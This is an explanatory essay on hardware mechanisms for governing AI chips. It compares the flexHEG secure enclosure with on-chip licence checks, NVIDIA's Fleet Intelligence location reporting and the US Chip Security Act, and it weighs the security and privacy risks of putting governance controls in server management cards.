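Much of the research on hardware governance puts the trusted part in or beside the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called flexHEG, which places the accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor in one tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the secure processor, which can block or encrypt it. The secure processor's firmware could require a licence, limit the size of a training run or restrict how many chips work together.

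Replacing the management card would not affect this check. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the secure processor would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, perhaps by blowing microscopic fuses. This is strong protection against replacement but makes repairs expensive, because a fault in a cheap security part could force the owner to buy a new accelerator.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible. They are less sure that engineers can make it secure enough without losing too much performance for the price. They describe work on a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, but they don't intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements.

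Ansari compares flexHEG with a second design, which spreads many small licence checks across the chip. Each check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would use at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors. Chip area is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The spread-out checks lack a single protective enclosure, while flexHEG depends on one processor that handles all the accelerator's traffic. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development.

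Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, instead of absolute protection. For a management card, this means the operator may be able to replace it, but the verifier must find out soon enough to act. A card can meet that standard for reports if a missing or invalid signature leads to an investigation, but not for a rule whose first violation would cause serious harm.

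For machines already in use, the best choice is probably to use reports signed by the accelerators, where they support it, and cross-check them against the card's inventory and power readings. For new machines, the accelerator should hold the governance key and enforce any licence. A check on the host board is a reasonable alternative if the chip maker won't add these functions and the accelerators are difficult to move.

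### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA already offers a reporting system that doesn't depend on the management card. Customers install the Fleet Intelligence software agent on the host. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration with a key that traces back to NVIDIA, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the product, these checks run daily or on demand. The agent supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but signed checks don't work on Hopper, the oldest of the three, so reports about Hopper chips such as the H100 give the verifier weaker evidence.

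Replacing the management card wouldn't remove the agent or the GPU's key. A hostile card might still interfere with the host and stop the agent from reporting. It couldn't forge the GPU's signature, although it might be able to falsify unsigned data such as temperatures.

A GPU's location is less certain than its identity. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* list a location field in version 1.9, but it isn't clear from the field's name whether the GPU, the network or the customer supplied the value. A regulator should ask which part of the location report the GPU signs.

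The software has no enforcement function. NVIDIA announced it as an opt-in service that can read data but can't change how a GPU operates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that NVIDIA couldn't use it to switch off smuggled chips even after finding them.

Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some customers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to use it for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery. Site visits could catch a server that stops reporting or reports the wrong location.

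### What the US Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill against chip smuggling, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

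News reports differ on how strict the Chip Security Act is. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a statement from the bill's supporters, says it mandates location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements.

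The Act's text explains much of the difference. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose among them and impose a requirement within a year of enactment. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted definition supports the narrower reading. According to Eastland, the December version also allowed either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and her sources said the text had changed little.

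A management card that reported inventory could therefore qualify, but the Act wouldn't require companies to use one or require the card to enforce a licence. The duty applies to chips that companies export or transfer to or within foreign countries, so it wouldn't create a general system for monitoring AI servers inside the United States.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, which would give an operator time to move hardware. Random inspections would fix this. Electronic reports have the same problem. If a card responds only at scheduled times, someone could swap it out during the long gaps between responses and put it back before the next one. Challenging the card at unpredictable times would make this harder.

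In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster had no written confirmation and that NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about it. NVIDIA's requirement for overseas cloud providers is better evidence of feasibility, at least for reporting location, but it is no evidence that a remote licence check would work safely.

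### The case against a control channel that owners can't remove

BMCs have a poor security record for a part that might hold a remote off switch. In one firmware package that many server makers use, NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, including one that needed no login. After taking control of the BMC, the team used its remote console to enter the host's operating system without a password. It also changed the host's boot settings and disabled secure boot. A flaw in compulsory governance firmware could expose many companies to the same attack, and those companies wouldn't be allowed to remove the firmware.

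The BMC can already switch off the server, but a licence check gives an outsider a say in how the BMC uses that power. An attacker who stole the regulator's key might be able to stop thousands of servers at once. A safer design would have no remote "off" command. The accelerator would stop only when a licence expired, which would give owners time to respond if the licensing service failed or someone attacked it.

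NVIDIA also advises owners to keep BMCs on isolated networks and never expose them to the internet. A rule that required every card to contact a government server directly would conflict with this advice. The owner could instead run a relay that collects signed reports from the cards and forwards them. The relay could delay a report but couldn't forge one, and the owner could inspect everything that left the building.

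Privacy is a separate objection. One power reading per second adds up to about 2.6 million readings per server in 30 days. Together they might reveal when a company trains its models and how quickly it is expanding. For many rules, a monthly total would be enough. The card could also send a hash of the detailed log:

commitment = hash(detailed log ‖ random secret)

The owner would keep the log and the secret, and disclose them only in a dispute. The verifier could then check that nobody had changed the log since the card sent the hash. This wouldn't prove that the original readings were correct, so the verifier would still need a few independent power measurements.

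Petrie and colleagues go further and try to avoid routine reporting. In flexHEG, the secure processor would enforce rules locally and send nothing without the owner's permission and review. Its design would be open source, and the accelerator could work without an internet connection. This would protect confidential work better than continuous monitoring, but it would give the regulator less information about failures, so the enclosure and firmware would have to be more trustworthy.

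Owners may also fear that a regulator will add stricter rules after they have bought the hardware. FlexHEG could require a firmware update every three months, which would make such rules hard to refuse. As safeguards, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to sign each update and always letting an owner return to a permanently approved version with only a basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size.

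Requiring any five of seven parties to approve an update makes abuse by one government harder, but it also lets any three block an update and so delay an urgent security fix. Security fixes could follow a separate procedure with fewer signatures if independent reviewers confirm that the fix doesn't add new restrictions.

People who oppose any governance mechanism have to account for the weaknesses of the present system. Asianet Newsable reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Sales records and company promises can't show where a chip went after delivery. But smuggling is a stronger reason to collect evidence of a chip's identity and location than to install a device that can stop every owner's accelerators.

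Placement also affects owners. If the governance key is on the management card, a regulator has to restrict which cards and BMC firmware an owner can use, even when the approved firmware has a known flaw. If the key is in the accelerator, the owner can replace the card, install open firmware or disconnect the BMC from the network without losing the governance function. The accelerator would then need the independent security review and the limits on outside control, because the owner couldn't remove the function from it.
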